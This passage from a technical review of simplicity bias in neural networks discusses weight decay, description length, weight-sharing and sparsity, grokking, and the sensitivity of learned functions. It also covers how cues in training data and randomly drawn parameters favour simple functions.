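The description-length penalty also shortened some golden networks that were longer than necessary. In the search over whole networks, the Dyck-2 network went from 579 bits to 327. With a fixed architecture, though, the choice of penalty made almost no difference on the simplest languages. Many of the larger gaps come from networks that assigned zero probability to a symbol that occurred. That makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced the zeros with $10^{-10}$, and the size of these gaps depends on that value.

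They also started gradient descent from golden networks for three of the languages. On Dyck-1, which has only one kind of bracket, the gap grew from 0.8 percent to 1.0 percent without a penalty, 4.4 percent with L2 and 5.0 percent with L1. Some drift is unavoidable with a penalty, because the loss is almost flat at a correct solution while the penalties still push the weights toward smaller values. They list only one penalty strength, $\lambda = 1$, and one random seed for this experiment. A weaker penalty might have widened the gap much less.

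Gradient descent can't minimize description length, since a tiny change in a weight can turn a short fraction into a long one. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, plots the penalties around an optimal network and shows smooth surfaces for L1 and L2 but a highly irregular one for description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for transformers, there are description-length objectives whose minimum compresses any dataset optimally, up to a constant, as resources grow. These objectives may also be hard to optimize.

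A norm can track description length if the weights have limited precision. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers transformers that apply one block of layers over and over, with a memory that grows at each step, so that they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$ and lies between fixed limits. For a function with Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the smallest norm of a network that computes it satisfies

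$$\min_\theta \frac{\sum_i |\theta_i|^p}{\delta^p} \;\sim\; \frac{K}{\log_2 K},$$

where $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K$ grows. Setting $p = 1$ gives the L1 norm, and $p = 2$ gives the squared norm used in weight decay.

The proof converts between networks and programs. Every non-zero weight has a size of at least $\delta$, so the left-hand side is at least the number $N$ of non-zero weights. Recording each one's position takes about $\log_2 N$ bits, so the network can be turned into a program of roughly $N\log_2 N$ bits. Conversely, a sparse matrix can store an $n$-bit program in its pattern of zeros and non-zeros, using about $n/\log_2 n$ non-zero weights of size $\delta$. A small circuit then reads the matrix and runs the program. The norm here amounts to a count of connections, so L1 and L2 give the same result.

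Programs of ordinary size are far from the limit. For a program of a million bits, $K/\log_2 K$ is about 50,000, but the matrix sizes in Musat's construction require about 375,000 non-zero weights, plus those in the reading circuit. The theorem applies to the best possible setting of the weights and doesn't cover training. Its link to optimal compression also requires a decay strength matched to the complexity of the task. Random weights don't seem to give the same preference. As networks of this kind with independently drawn weights get larger, either almost none have a small norm or almost none produce any output.

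For networks without a loop, Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, relates a different norm to circuit size, the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to approximate a function. He works with residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the previous one. In its simplest form, his measure is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \,\lVert \partial_{\theta_i} f_\theta \rVert ,$$

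an L1 norm that weights each parameter by how much a change in it would affect the output. If $R$ is small, one can delete all but about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ connections while changing the output by no more than about $\epsilon$, and what remains converts into a small circuit. The rigorous version uses a stricter measure and applies to functions whose circuits grow faster than $1/\epsilon^2$ as the error $\epsilon$ shrinks.

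The match is loose, since converting a circuit into a network and back can square its size. Minimizing the norm could therefore yield a circuit of a million gates when a thousand would be enough. Ordinary weight decay also doesn't minimize this norm. Jacot notes that for deep fully connected networks, a small L2 norm corresponds to a kind of low rank instead.

### Sharing weights

A constraint acts like a prior that gives the forbidden settings a probability of zero, and so an infinite code length. A layer that turns an image of 28 by 28 pixels into another of the same size has $784^2 = 614{,}656$ weights if every output depends on every input through its own weight. A convolution with a 3-by-3 patch of weights has nine. At 11.3 bits per weight, the convolution takes about 100 bits to encode, while the fully connected layer takes about 7 million. But the convolution has to treat all positions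 alike, apart from the edges, so it can't compute a rule that applies only in the top left corner.

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer shares weights between steps of the computation. A standard transformer with 24 layers has 24 sets of weights, while a looped one can use a single set 24 times. This restricts what 24 layers can compute, but lets the same weights run for more steps. Standard networks have bounded depth or memory, so they can't run every program. Musat recounts earlier work showing that a transformer can run any program if it loops and has enough context. Writing out intermediate steps before an answer has the same effect, because the model runs again on its own output.

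The seven-digit parity network described earlier needs another first-layer unit for each extra digit. A looped network can compute parity for a string of any length with the same weights, by keeping one bit of memory and flipping it at every 1. Looping therefore brings the architecture's measure of simplicity closer to program length.

### Sparse connections

One can also force most of the weights to be zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* to make language models easier to understand. They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They began with dense models and lowered the share of non-zero weights during training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

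To see how the models solved particular problems, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it with everything else held at its average activity. In sparse models, these circuits had roughly 16 times fewer connections than in dense models with about the same loss on the training text. Deleting the few parts in a circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the model relied on them.

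The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text so far and checking whether the average is above a threshold. This simple rule can fail because a long list dilutes the average. Gao and colleagues used this flaw to construct long nested lists that the model closed wrongly, and similarly capable dense models failed on them too.

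Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, both for training and for use. With the total number of parameters fixed, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its loss. Making it wider with the same number of non-zero weights shrinks the circuits and lowers the loss. However, a wider model takes more bits to describe because each non-zero weight has more possible positions. Doubling the number of positions adds about one bit per non-zero weight. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters while keeping the circuits understandable.

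A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Both results come from small models. They show that a strong constraint can produce small circuits for simple tasks, but its drawbacks rule it out for the largest models.

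### Grokking

Weight decay can also change which solution a network uses after it has fitted the training set. Addition modulo 113 wraps around after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37, and there are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs to add. A small transformer trained on some of these pairs may soon get all of its training pairs right while doing badly on the rest. If training continues long enough, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to 100 percent. Power and colleagues discovered this delay in 2021 and named it grokking.

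Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why training keeps changing a network that already answers every training example correctly. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the loss keeps falling as the right answer's score rises further above the others. Larger scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Suppose the network contains one circuit that stores the training pairs and another that does the addition by turning the numbers into angles and adding those. If the second circuit is more efficient, in the paper's sense of producing the same logits with a smaller weight norm, then strengthening it and weakening the first lowers the total objective. Generalization is delayed because the efficient circuit takes longer to learn.

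They first checked this reasoning in a simulation in which both circuits were fixed lookup tables and training set only how strongly each contributed. The simulation reproduced grokking. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss.

The explanation also predicts that the size of the training set matters. A memorizing circuit has to store more with each new example, while the rule for addition stays the same. At $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits per answer, 1,500 arbitrary answers take about 10,200 bits, and 3,000 take twice that. Memorizing should therefore take less storage than the rule when the training set is small enough, and more once it exceeds some critical size.

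Varma and colleagues measured the norm required by memorization and by the trigonometric solution separately. They trained some networks on random labels, which could only be memorized, and others on enough data that nearly all of the output came from the trigonometric solution. The norm needed for a given logit rose with the size of the dataset in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the others. Individual runs varied a lot, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm for the same logit than some generalizing ones.

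They then took networks that had learned to add perfectly and continued training them on only part of the data. When that part was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped from near perfect to near zero, although the networks had seen no new examples. They call this ungrokking. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried. They had predicted this because changing the strength scales the penalty on both circuits equally. They also looked for networks that would end up with a mixture of the two circuits. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six clearly settled at an intermediate accuracy, 83 percent in one example. This outcome is consistent with the theory but doesn't follow from it, so ungrokking is the better test.

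Weight decay is one cause of the switch to the simpler solution in these small networks, but it can't be the only one, because networks can grok without it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, citing experiments by Power and colleagues and by Thilak and colleagues. Grokking without weight decay was slower and often much harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that some other effect, such as a bias in gradient descent itself, favours the same circuit and adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain why weaker decay lengthens the delay without making grokking impossible, but they did not test it. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, instead treat grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing.

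### Weight decay in language models

Large language models usually train with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. With the update rule that Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give, the parameters after a step are

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1 - \gamma\lambda)\,\theta_t - \gamma\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon},$$

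where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1.

The decay term is not divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and Musat points out that this breaks the interpretation as a Gaussian prior. When the gradient and decay terms balance, $\hat m_t \approx -\lambda\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,\theta_t$. An ordinary L2 penalty would need strength $\lambda\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ to give the same balance, so in effect each parameter has its own penalty strength, which depends on the size of its gradients.

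The weight decay rule also determines how long a model keeps what it learned from each batch. Every step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, so an update fades over about $1/(\gamma\lambda)$ steps. At a learning rate of $\gamma = 0.0003$, that is about 33,000 steps for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3,300 for $\lambda = 1$. If a layer normalizes its output, decay shrinks the weights that feed into it without changing the function the model computes. The next update then changes those weights by a larger proportion, so decay acts like a higher learning rate.

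These effects on optimization seem to matter most when a model reads each piece of text only once. The model then can't lower its loss by memorizing text it will see again, so a penalty has little overfitting to prevent. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares single and repeated reading in standard language models with a billion parameters, keeping the total amount of training the same. When the models read 96 billion tokens (word fragments) once, removing weight decay made training converge faster. When they read one billion tokens 96 times, removing it severely worsened both the loss on held-out text and the benchmark scores.

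Other studies with repeated data found similar results. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best weight decay was 1.6 for a model with 300 million parameters and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion, which are 16 and 32 times the usual setting. Without tuning the decay, one could wrongly conclude that the larger model was worse. High decay slowed progress at first, but the loss then fell quickly toward the end and finished lower. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) fitted a formula in which a single coefficient measures the harm from overfitting to repeated text. A decay of 1.0 reduced that coefficient by about 70 percent. A simplicity penalty should help most when a model has the most room to memorize, and these results fit that pattern, although none of them measures the simplicity of the learned function.

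Strong weight decay can also help when no text is repeated, at least in short runs. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a decay of 0.5 beat 0.1 in most runs except the longest, which used 16.8 billion tokens, and attributed this to faster training. Han and colleagues saw a similar pattern. With 20 training tokens per parameter, the decay with the lowest loss on held-out text was between 0.5 and 1.0, depending on the model. With 140, a decay of 0.1 did better than 0.3 or 1.0. Because the benefit disappears with longer training on fresh text, it looks more like faster optimization than protection against memorizing.

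But the loss doesn't capture everything that weight decay changes. Han and colleagues then trained their models on specific tasks, such as answering medical questions. For performance on these tasks, the best decay during the initial training was 1.0 for models with 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for the one with 140, so a model with a worse loss could end up performing better. They suggest this happened because simple linear rules could separate the models' internal representations more easily, the attention matrices changed, and the models overfit less. Kobayashi and colleagues found lower rank even without repeated data, which shows that decay can simplify the weights, by that measure, when there is little overfitting to prevent.

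## Evidence that networks fit simple functions without a penalty

If penalties were the main source of simplicity bias, a network trained without one should fit its training set but fail on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all small photographs in ten classes. They trained several image networks with and without weight decay and random cropping, which shows the network a slightly different piece of a picture each time. They then replaced all the training labels with random classes and trained again with the same settings.

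The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. Guessing would get 10 percent.

| Network | Decay and cropping | Cropping only | Decay only | Neither | Random labels, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 10.48 |
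| Fully connected, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 10.61 |

Every network classified more than 99 percent of its training images correctly, even when the labels were random. Weight decay changed Inception's test accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points and AlexNet's by at most 1.6. Cropping added three to four points to both. Without either technique, Inception still classified 85.75 percent of the test images correctly.

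These networks can fit random labels, so they are large enough to memorize the training set. They must therefore also be able to represent functions that fit the true training labels but fail on the test set. For example, the 50,000 training images with their true labels could be combined with the 10,000 test images with random ones. A network could almost certainly fit this combined set, because Zhang and colleagues also randomized only a share of the labels, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level they tried. The resulting network would have perfect accuracy on the original training images and get about a tenth of the test images right. Ordinary training, which never uses the test images, doesn't produce such a network.

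Weight decay did restrict memorization in one case: AlexNet trained with it failed to fit the random labels but still fitted the true ones. A penalty can therefore make memorization harder without being the reason the network generalizes.

Some preferences that a designer added remain after the penalties are switched off. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, so they share weights, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an explicit source of simplicity bias. The fully connected networks share no weights and still do five times better than chance. They do 33 points worse than Inception, but Inception differs from them in several ways besides weight-sharing.

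Test accuracy shows that training found functions suited to photographs, but not whether those functions are simple. To find that out, one has to measure the functions or use data with a known rule.

### Patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit and colleagues (2017) tracked networks as they trained to a perfect fit. They found that networks learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize the noise in individual ones.

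In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a task whose rule they knew exactly. Each input is a string of 40 binary digits, and its label is the parity of four of them. The network has to work out which four. When the researchers flipped 10 percent of the training labels, the transformers' training accuracy levelled off at 90 percent, while their accuracy on new, correctly labelled strings reached 100 percent. The transformers had learned the rule and applied it even to the training strings with wrong labels. In some runs, they began to fit the wrong labels after many more steps.

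The rule takes far fewer bits to describe than the noise. There are 91,390 ways to choose four digits out of 40, so specifying the right four takes about 17 bits. If 10 percent of 30,000 labels are wrong, specifying which ones takes about 14,000 bits.

But not every network learns the pattern first. Bhattamishra and colleagues gave the same task to LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a string one digit at a time and update an internal memory. Even without any wrong labels, the LSTMs memorized the labels instead of learning the 17-bit rule. They reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set but stayed close to 50 percent on new strings.

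### The order in which networks learn functions

Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent first learn a function close to a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The networks keep this linear part as they learn more complicated functions.

Networks also learn simple statistics of their data before more complex ones. In text, the frequency of each word is a first-order statistic, and the frequency of each pair of words is a second-order one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50,000 single-word frequencies but 2.5 billion frequencies for ordered pairs. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose and colleagues (2024) made artificial data that matched real data only in low-order statistics. Networks did well on this data early in training but got worse later, as they came to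 rely on higher-order structure. Rende and colleagues (2024) found the same order in transformers that fill in missing words. They compared how well the models predicted text from several altered datasets, each of which preserved only the relations among groups of words up to a certain size.

Rahaman and colleagues (2019) found that networks learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias in trained forecasting models. These models cut a series of measurements into patches before processing it. On a signal made of a slow wave and a fast one, a model with patches of 16 measurements largely missed the fast wave, while smaller patches can capture some of this detail. Yu and colleagues suggest that the slow parts dominate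 because most of the structure in typical training data is slow, which would mean that the bias comes partly from the data.

Bhattamishra and colleagues made 20 datasets, each with 1,000 randomly labelled random 40-digit strings, and trained 100 transformers and 100 LSTMs until they fitted all the labels. After each pass through the data, they measured average sensitivity, the average number of digits in a string that would change the output if flipped one at a time. It rose gradually during training in both kinds of network. Because the labels were random, no pattern in the data can explain why the networks learned less sensitive functions first. The cause must be the architecture, the starting point or the optimizer, but the experiment doesn't show which. The networks also started with low sensitivity, so some of the rise is a move away from the starting point.

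In many training runs, networks learn simple functions first, but a network that memorizes early can become simpler later. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) tracked sensitivity in transformers that grokked modular addition. Sensitivity fell as the networks moved from memorizing to a general rule, while the training loss stayed flat.

### Transformers' preference for low sensitivity

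After fitting all the random labels, the transformers consistently computed less sensitive functions than the LSTMs, across 15 datasets and 100 models per dataset. Almost all functions that fit 1,000 labels on 40-digit strings have an average sensitivity near 20, so the two kinds of network learned different functions from among those that fit equally well. The data were the same, so the difference must depend on the architecture, but the optimizer may also act differently on the two.

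Low sensitivity often goes together with other kinds of simplicity, such as depending on only a few inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues separated these two properties in a small experiment with a single attention layer. Each sequence contained two cues, either of which was enough to predict the label. One cue was a single kind of token that depended on the label, and the other was a majority vote among many kinds of tokens, most of which indicated the right label.

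In one version, each sequence had three copies of the single token, and the vote was three to two. Replacing one token could overturn the vote but couldn't outweigh the three copies, so the sensitivity, or share of replacements that changed the answer, was 0.29 for the vote and 0 for the single token. In the other version, the single token occurred once and the vote was 12 to 5, which gave sensitivities of 0 for the vote and 0.03 for the single token. The researchers then swapped the single token for its opposite in the test set. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second, so the model had used the less sensitive cue both times, even when that meant depending on many kinds of tokens. But the less sensitive cue also had the larger margin in both versions, so the model may simply have learned the stronger signal.

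Vasudeva and colleagues measured sensitivity on real data by adding a little noise to one part of the input, such as a patch of an image, and checking whether the predicted class changed. By this measure, transformers were less sensitive than convolutional and fully connected networks on images, and less sensitive than LSTMs on text. However, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers ended up less sensitive than LSTMs on two sets of reviews labelled as positive or negative. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, because the gap between architectures was smaller when Vasudeva and colleagues added noise to the whole input at once.

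The preference also has limits in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) argues from theory that transformers should be effectively unable to learn "copy the first digit" on long inputs. The function's average sensitivity is only 1, but no input has a sensitivity of zero, because flipping the first digit always changes the output. Transformers still learned it at practical input lengths.

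### Parity as a hard case

Which of two functions is easier to learn can depend on the architecture. Parity of all 40 digits has a sensitivity of 40, the maximum, while parity of four of them has a sensitivity of 4. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers failed to fit and generalize on the full parity, which LSTMs learned easily. The transformers succeeded on the four-digit version, but the LSTMs only memorized the training data. A machine that reads a string from left to right, as an LSTM does, can compute full parity with a single bit of memory, but it must track its position to pick out four particular digits.

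Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that a bias toward low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success on the four-digit version. The transformers could learn the rule from 2,500 examples, but with 1,000 they memorized the examples in every run.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with fully connected networks on parity of half the digits, where the network has to find out which half. Both learned the 16-digit version from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible strings. Parity of eight digits has an average sensitivity of 8, the same as a random function of 16 digits, so a preference for low sensitivity can't explain why the networks found the rule instead of memorizing. A preference for short descriptions could, since naming the eight relevant digits takes only 14 bits.

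With 80,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the fully connected network could learn parity on up to 22 digits, but the transformer could not learn it on 18. The table shows the transformer's percentage accuracy on the 18-digit task, first with a fixed number of training steps and then with a number proportional to the size of the training set.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training | 10,000 steps: test | 1.25 steps per example: training | 1.25 steps per example: test |
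|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 | 53.7 | 81.7 | 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 75.7 | 86.7 | 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 | 54.9 | 79.2 | 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer memorized. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it didn't fit the training set. It learned the rule perfectly when given ten times as many steps, so it had only needed more training. But more steps didn't solve the problem on longer strings. On 22-digit strings, training accuracy fell from 90 percent with 24,000 examples to 77 percent with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps for the larger set.

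The failures are evidence about how hard it is for an optimizer to find a rule, although Paren attributes them to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. Simplicity bias is a preference among functions that fit the training data, and a network stuck at 50 percent training accuracy hasn't found one.

Paren's two networks also differed in more than architecture. The transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, a lower learning rate, and dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal signals to zero at each step. It also had weight decay, but this can hardly have mattered. At a decay strength of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0001, an update takes about 10 million steps to fade, and the longest of these runs had 300,000 steps.

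The transformers did worse than the fully connected networks on long parities, but they handled wrong labels better. When Paren flipped some of the training labels, the fully connected networks often memorized the errors, while the transformers were more likely to learn the rule.

### Noise in the inputs

A preference for low sensitivity can lead a network to the wrong rule if the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed each label from a clean string, then flipped some of the string's digits before giving it to the network. They tested whether the network would learn the rule that produced the labels and apply it to clean strings.

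In one task, the label is 1 if at least two of four particular digits are 1, but the network receives a noisy copy of the string in which each digit is flipped with probability 0.32. If exactly one of the four digits is 1 in the noisy copy, the original rule gives 0, but the probability that the true label is 1 is 54 percent, so the best guess is 1. If all four are 0, that probability is 38 percent, so the best guess is 0. The best rule for noisy strings is therefore "at least one of the four digits is 1", which is wrong 29.8 percent of the time. The original rule is wrong 32.0 percent of the time, which is worse than always answering 1. The best rule also has a lower average sensitivity, 0.5 compared with 1.5 for the original rule.

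Transformers usually failed to learn the original rule in this task, but the simpler rule also has a lower loss, so these failures don't show a simplicity bias. The same problem affects the broader results. Peters and colleagues drew 3,200 random rules that depend on five to eight digits, and the best rule for noisy strings was never more sensitive than the original. Transformers learned the original only when the two rules had nearly the same sensitivity and nearly the same error.

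For a cleaner test, Peters and colleagues designed a rule that was much more sensitive than the best guess on noisy strings but had almost as low an error. Transformers moved toward the less sensitive rule. LSTMs also failed to learn the designed rule, but they memorized the training set instead. When the researchers changed the loss to reward sensitivity, transformers learned the designed rule for a narrow range of reward strengths. This fits a preference for low sensitivity, although the less sensitive rule still had a slight advantage in the loss.

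Parity, and majority over an odd number of digits, are exceptions because the original rule is also the best guess for noisy strings. Transformers did well on both. When the label was the majority of five digits in strings of 20 or 40 digits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at moderate noise levels. Experiments that use only these two rules would therefore make transformers look much more robust to noisy inputs than they are on most rules.

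### Simple cues that stop working

Real training sets often contain several cues that predict the label. In photographs of birds, water birds usually appear in front of water, so a network can get most of the labels right from the background. A network that relies on the background misclassifies a duck on a lawn. Researchers call a cue like the background a shortcut, or a spurious feature, because it works only as long as it matches the label in the test images as it did in the training images.

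In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) showed that networks can rely entirely on the simplest cue, even when more complex cues are more accurate, and that this can hurt generalization. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. Two common remedies, averaging several networks and training on deliberately altered inputs, did little to help.

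Paren studied a harder choice between five weak cues, each a short parity that matched the label 60 percent of the time, and one strong cue, a parity that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted about 99.9 percent of the training labels, but they struggled to use the strong cue once it was ten digits long. When each weak cue had only two digits, they failed only once the strong cue reached 14. Fully connected networks improved when every training step used fresh examples, but transformers often got worse, even though memorizing was no longer possible.

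A cue's length, its accuracy and the amount of data thus all affect whether a network uses it. To predict which cue a network will use, we have to express all three in a common unit.

### How much data it takes to switch cues

Marty and colleagues do this with the two-part code, which adds the bits for a model to the bits for the labels given that model. No model can avoid the bits due to real randomness in the labels, so these drop out of the comparison. What remains for a model $p$ is

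$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits for the model, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the true probabilities. If model $A$ is cheaper to describe and model $B$ predicts better, their total lengths are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{L(B) - L(A)}{D(A) - D(B)} .$$

Below $N^*$, model $A$ gives the shorter code, and above it model $B$ does.

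Suppose a model that uses only the background takes 100 bits to describe and is right 75 percent of the time. A model that uses the bird's shape takes 1,100 bits and is always right. Encoding a label with the background model takes $-0.75\log_2 0.75 - 0.25\log_2 0.25 = 0.811$ bits on average, and the shape model needs none. The switch should come at

$$N^* = \frac{1{,}100 - 100}{0.811 - 0} \approx 1{,}233 .$$

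The background model totals 506 bits with 500 photographs and 4,156 bits with 5,000, while the shape model totals 1,100 bits in both cases. Switching to the shape model takes more data when the shortcut is more reliable in training. If the background were right 90 percent of the time, it would need only 0.469 bits per label, and the switch would move up to about 2,132 photographs.

Marty and colleagues tested this by training small fully connected networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. They coloured the digits so that colour also predicted the label, but only because one of two colour schemes was more common in the training set. To find out which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. In one experiment, colour alone predicted the label correctly 75 percent of the time, and shape always did. As the formula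 predicts, networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had more.

In a second experiment, more data made the networks less reliable. The two colour schemes were equally common, so colour alone didn't predict the label, and 15 percent of the labels didn't match the digit. Each image also had a binary pattern in its last column of pixels, drawn from 50 patterns for one colour scheme and 50 for the other. A network that had memorized all 100 patterns could identify the scheme and then use the colour to predict every label. Networks trained on an intermediate amount of data relied on the digit, but those trained on more data used the patterns instead. The latter would fail on images with new patterns, while a network trained on fewer images would still use the digit.

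The researchers varied the accuracy of the cues and the number of patterns, and compared the training-set size at which networks switched with the size predicted from the code lengths. The correlation was 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. The networks switched less abruptly than predicted. They combined cues for a while, whereas the theory considers models that each use one kind of cue.

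These networks were trained with weight decay, but it was too weak to explain the result. With a strength of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.001, an update again takes about 10 million steps to fade. At 64 images per step, that is more than 2,000 passes through even the full set of 280,000 digits, and training stopped after three passes without clear improvement.

The larger limitation is how Marty and colleagues estimated the model bits. They used prequential coding with the same kind of network, trained on data in which only one cue was informative, so a cue counted as simple if the network learned it quickly. The experiment shows that learning speed on separate cues predicts which one a network will use when several are present. It doesn't show why this network learns colour faster than shape. The architecture, the optimizer and the images all affect learning speed, and the experiment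 varied only the images.

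## Why random parameters tend to give simple functions

Researchers can separate the architecture's effect from those of the data and the optimizer by studying untrained networks. They draw every parameter at random, record which function the network computes, and repeat this many times. If simple functions come up more often than expected from their share of all possible functions, neither the labels nor gradient descent can be the cause.

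### Counting parameter settings

Write $f_\theta$ for the function that the parameter-function map assigns to the parameter setting $\theta$, and $p(\theta)$ for the distribution of the random draws. The prior probability of a function $f$ is the total weight of the settings that compute it,

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\; p(\theta)\, d\theta ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]$ is 1 if $\theta$ computes $f$ and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers estimate $P(f)$ by drawing many settings and counting how often $f$ appears.

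Suppose a single unit takes two binary inputs and outputs 1 if $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + c > 0$ and 0 otherwise, and each of its three parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1. There are then 27 parameter settings and 16 possible binary functions of the two inputs, few enough to count by hand.

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| Each of 11 others, including AND, OR and copying either input | 1 |
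| NAND, XOR and XNOR | 0 |

When $c = -1$, the sum is above zero only if both weights and both inputs are 1. Eight of the nine choices of weights therefore give "always 0", and the ninth gives AND. Changing a weight in those eight cases usually doesn't change the function.

The count favours the two constant functions, but it doesn't closely match how simple each function is. "Always 0" and "always 1" are equally short to describe, yet one has three times as many settings as the other. No setting computes NAND, which is AND with the output reversed. No setting could compute XOR, the parity of two digits, even if the three parameters could be any real numbers.

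The same collapse happens in a large network. If a hidden unit outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function. More generally, if fixing $k$ bits of the parameters determines the function, whatever the other bits are, then at least a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all settings compute it. Far fewer settings compute a function that depends on precise values of every parameter.

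### The coding-theorem bound

Valle Pérez and colleagues relate $P(f)$ to description length through a bound that Dingle, Camargo and Louis derived for input-output maps in general:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b} .$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, usually a Lempel-Ziv measure. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the map but not on $f$.

The bound follows from a way of describing functions. Suppose a short program can run the network on every parameter setting, with the parameters rounded to $n$ bits in total. The program can then list all the functions along with their probabilities. Once that list exists, an efficient code can name $f$ in about $-\log_2 P(f)$ bits. The program and the code word together describe $f$, so

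$$K(f) \le -\log_2 P(f) + K(\mathcal{M}) + K(n) + O(1),$$

where $K(\mathcal{M})$ is the length of a program for the parameter-function map. Rearranging gives $P(f) \le 2^{-K(f) + K(\mathcal{M}) + K(n) + O(1)}$. A function with a high probability must therefore have a short description. The constants $a$ and $b$ come in when one replaces $K$ with a measure that a computer can calculate.

The bound is useful only if the map is much simpler than a typical function it produces. The map must also have many more parameter settings than functions, a large number of functions, and some nonlinearity. It must not mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, whose complexity a compressor would overestimate.

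Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet these conditions. A program for the map only has to read the parameters, fill in the architecture and evaluate the network on every input. For reasonable architectures, the program's length grows with the logarithm of $n$, the number of input digits, while a typical function takes $2^n$ bits to describe. The program is therefore much shorter than that description when $n$ is large. With seven digits, the program is probably longer than the 128 bits of a typical function, so the theorem gives a formula to test but guarantees very little.

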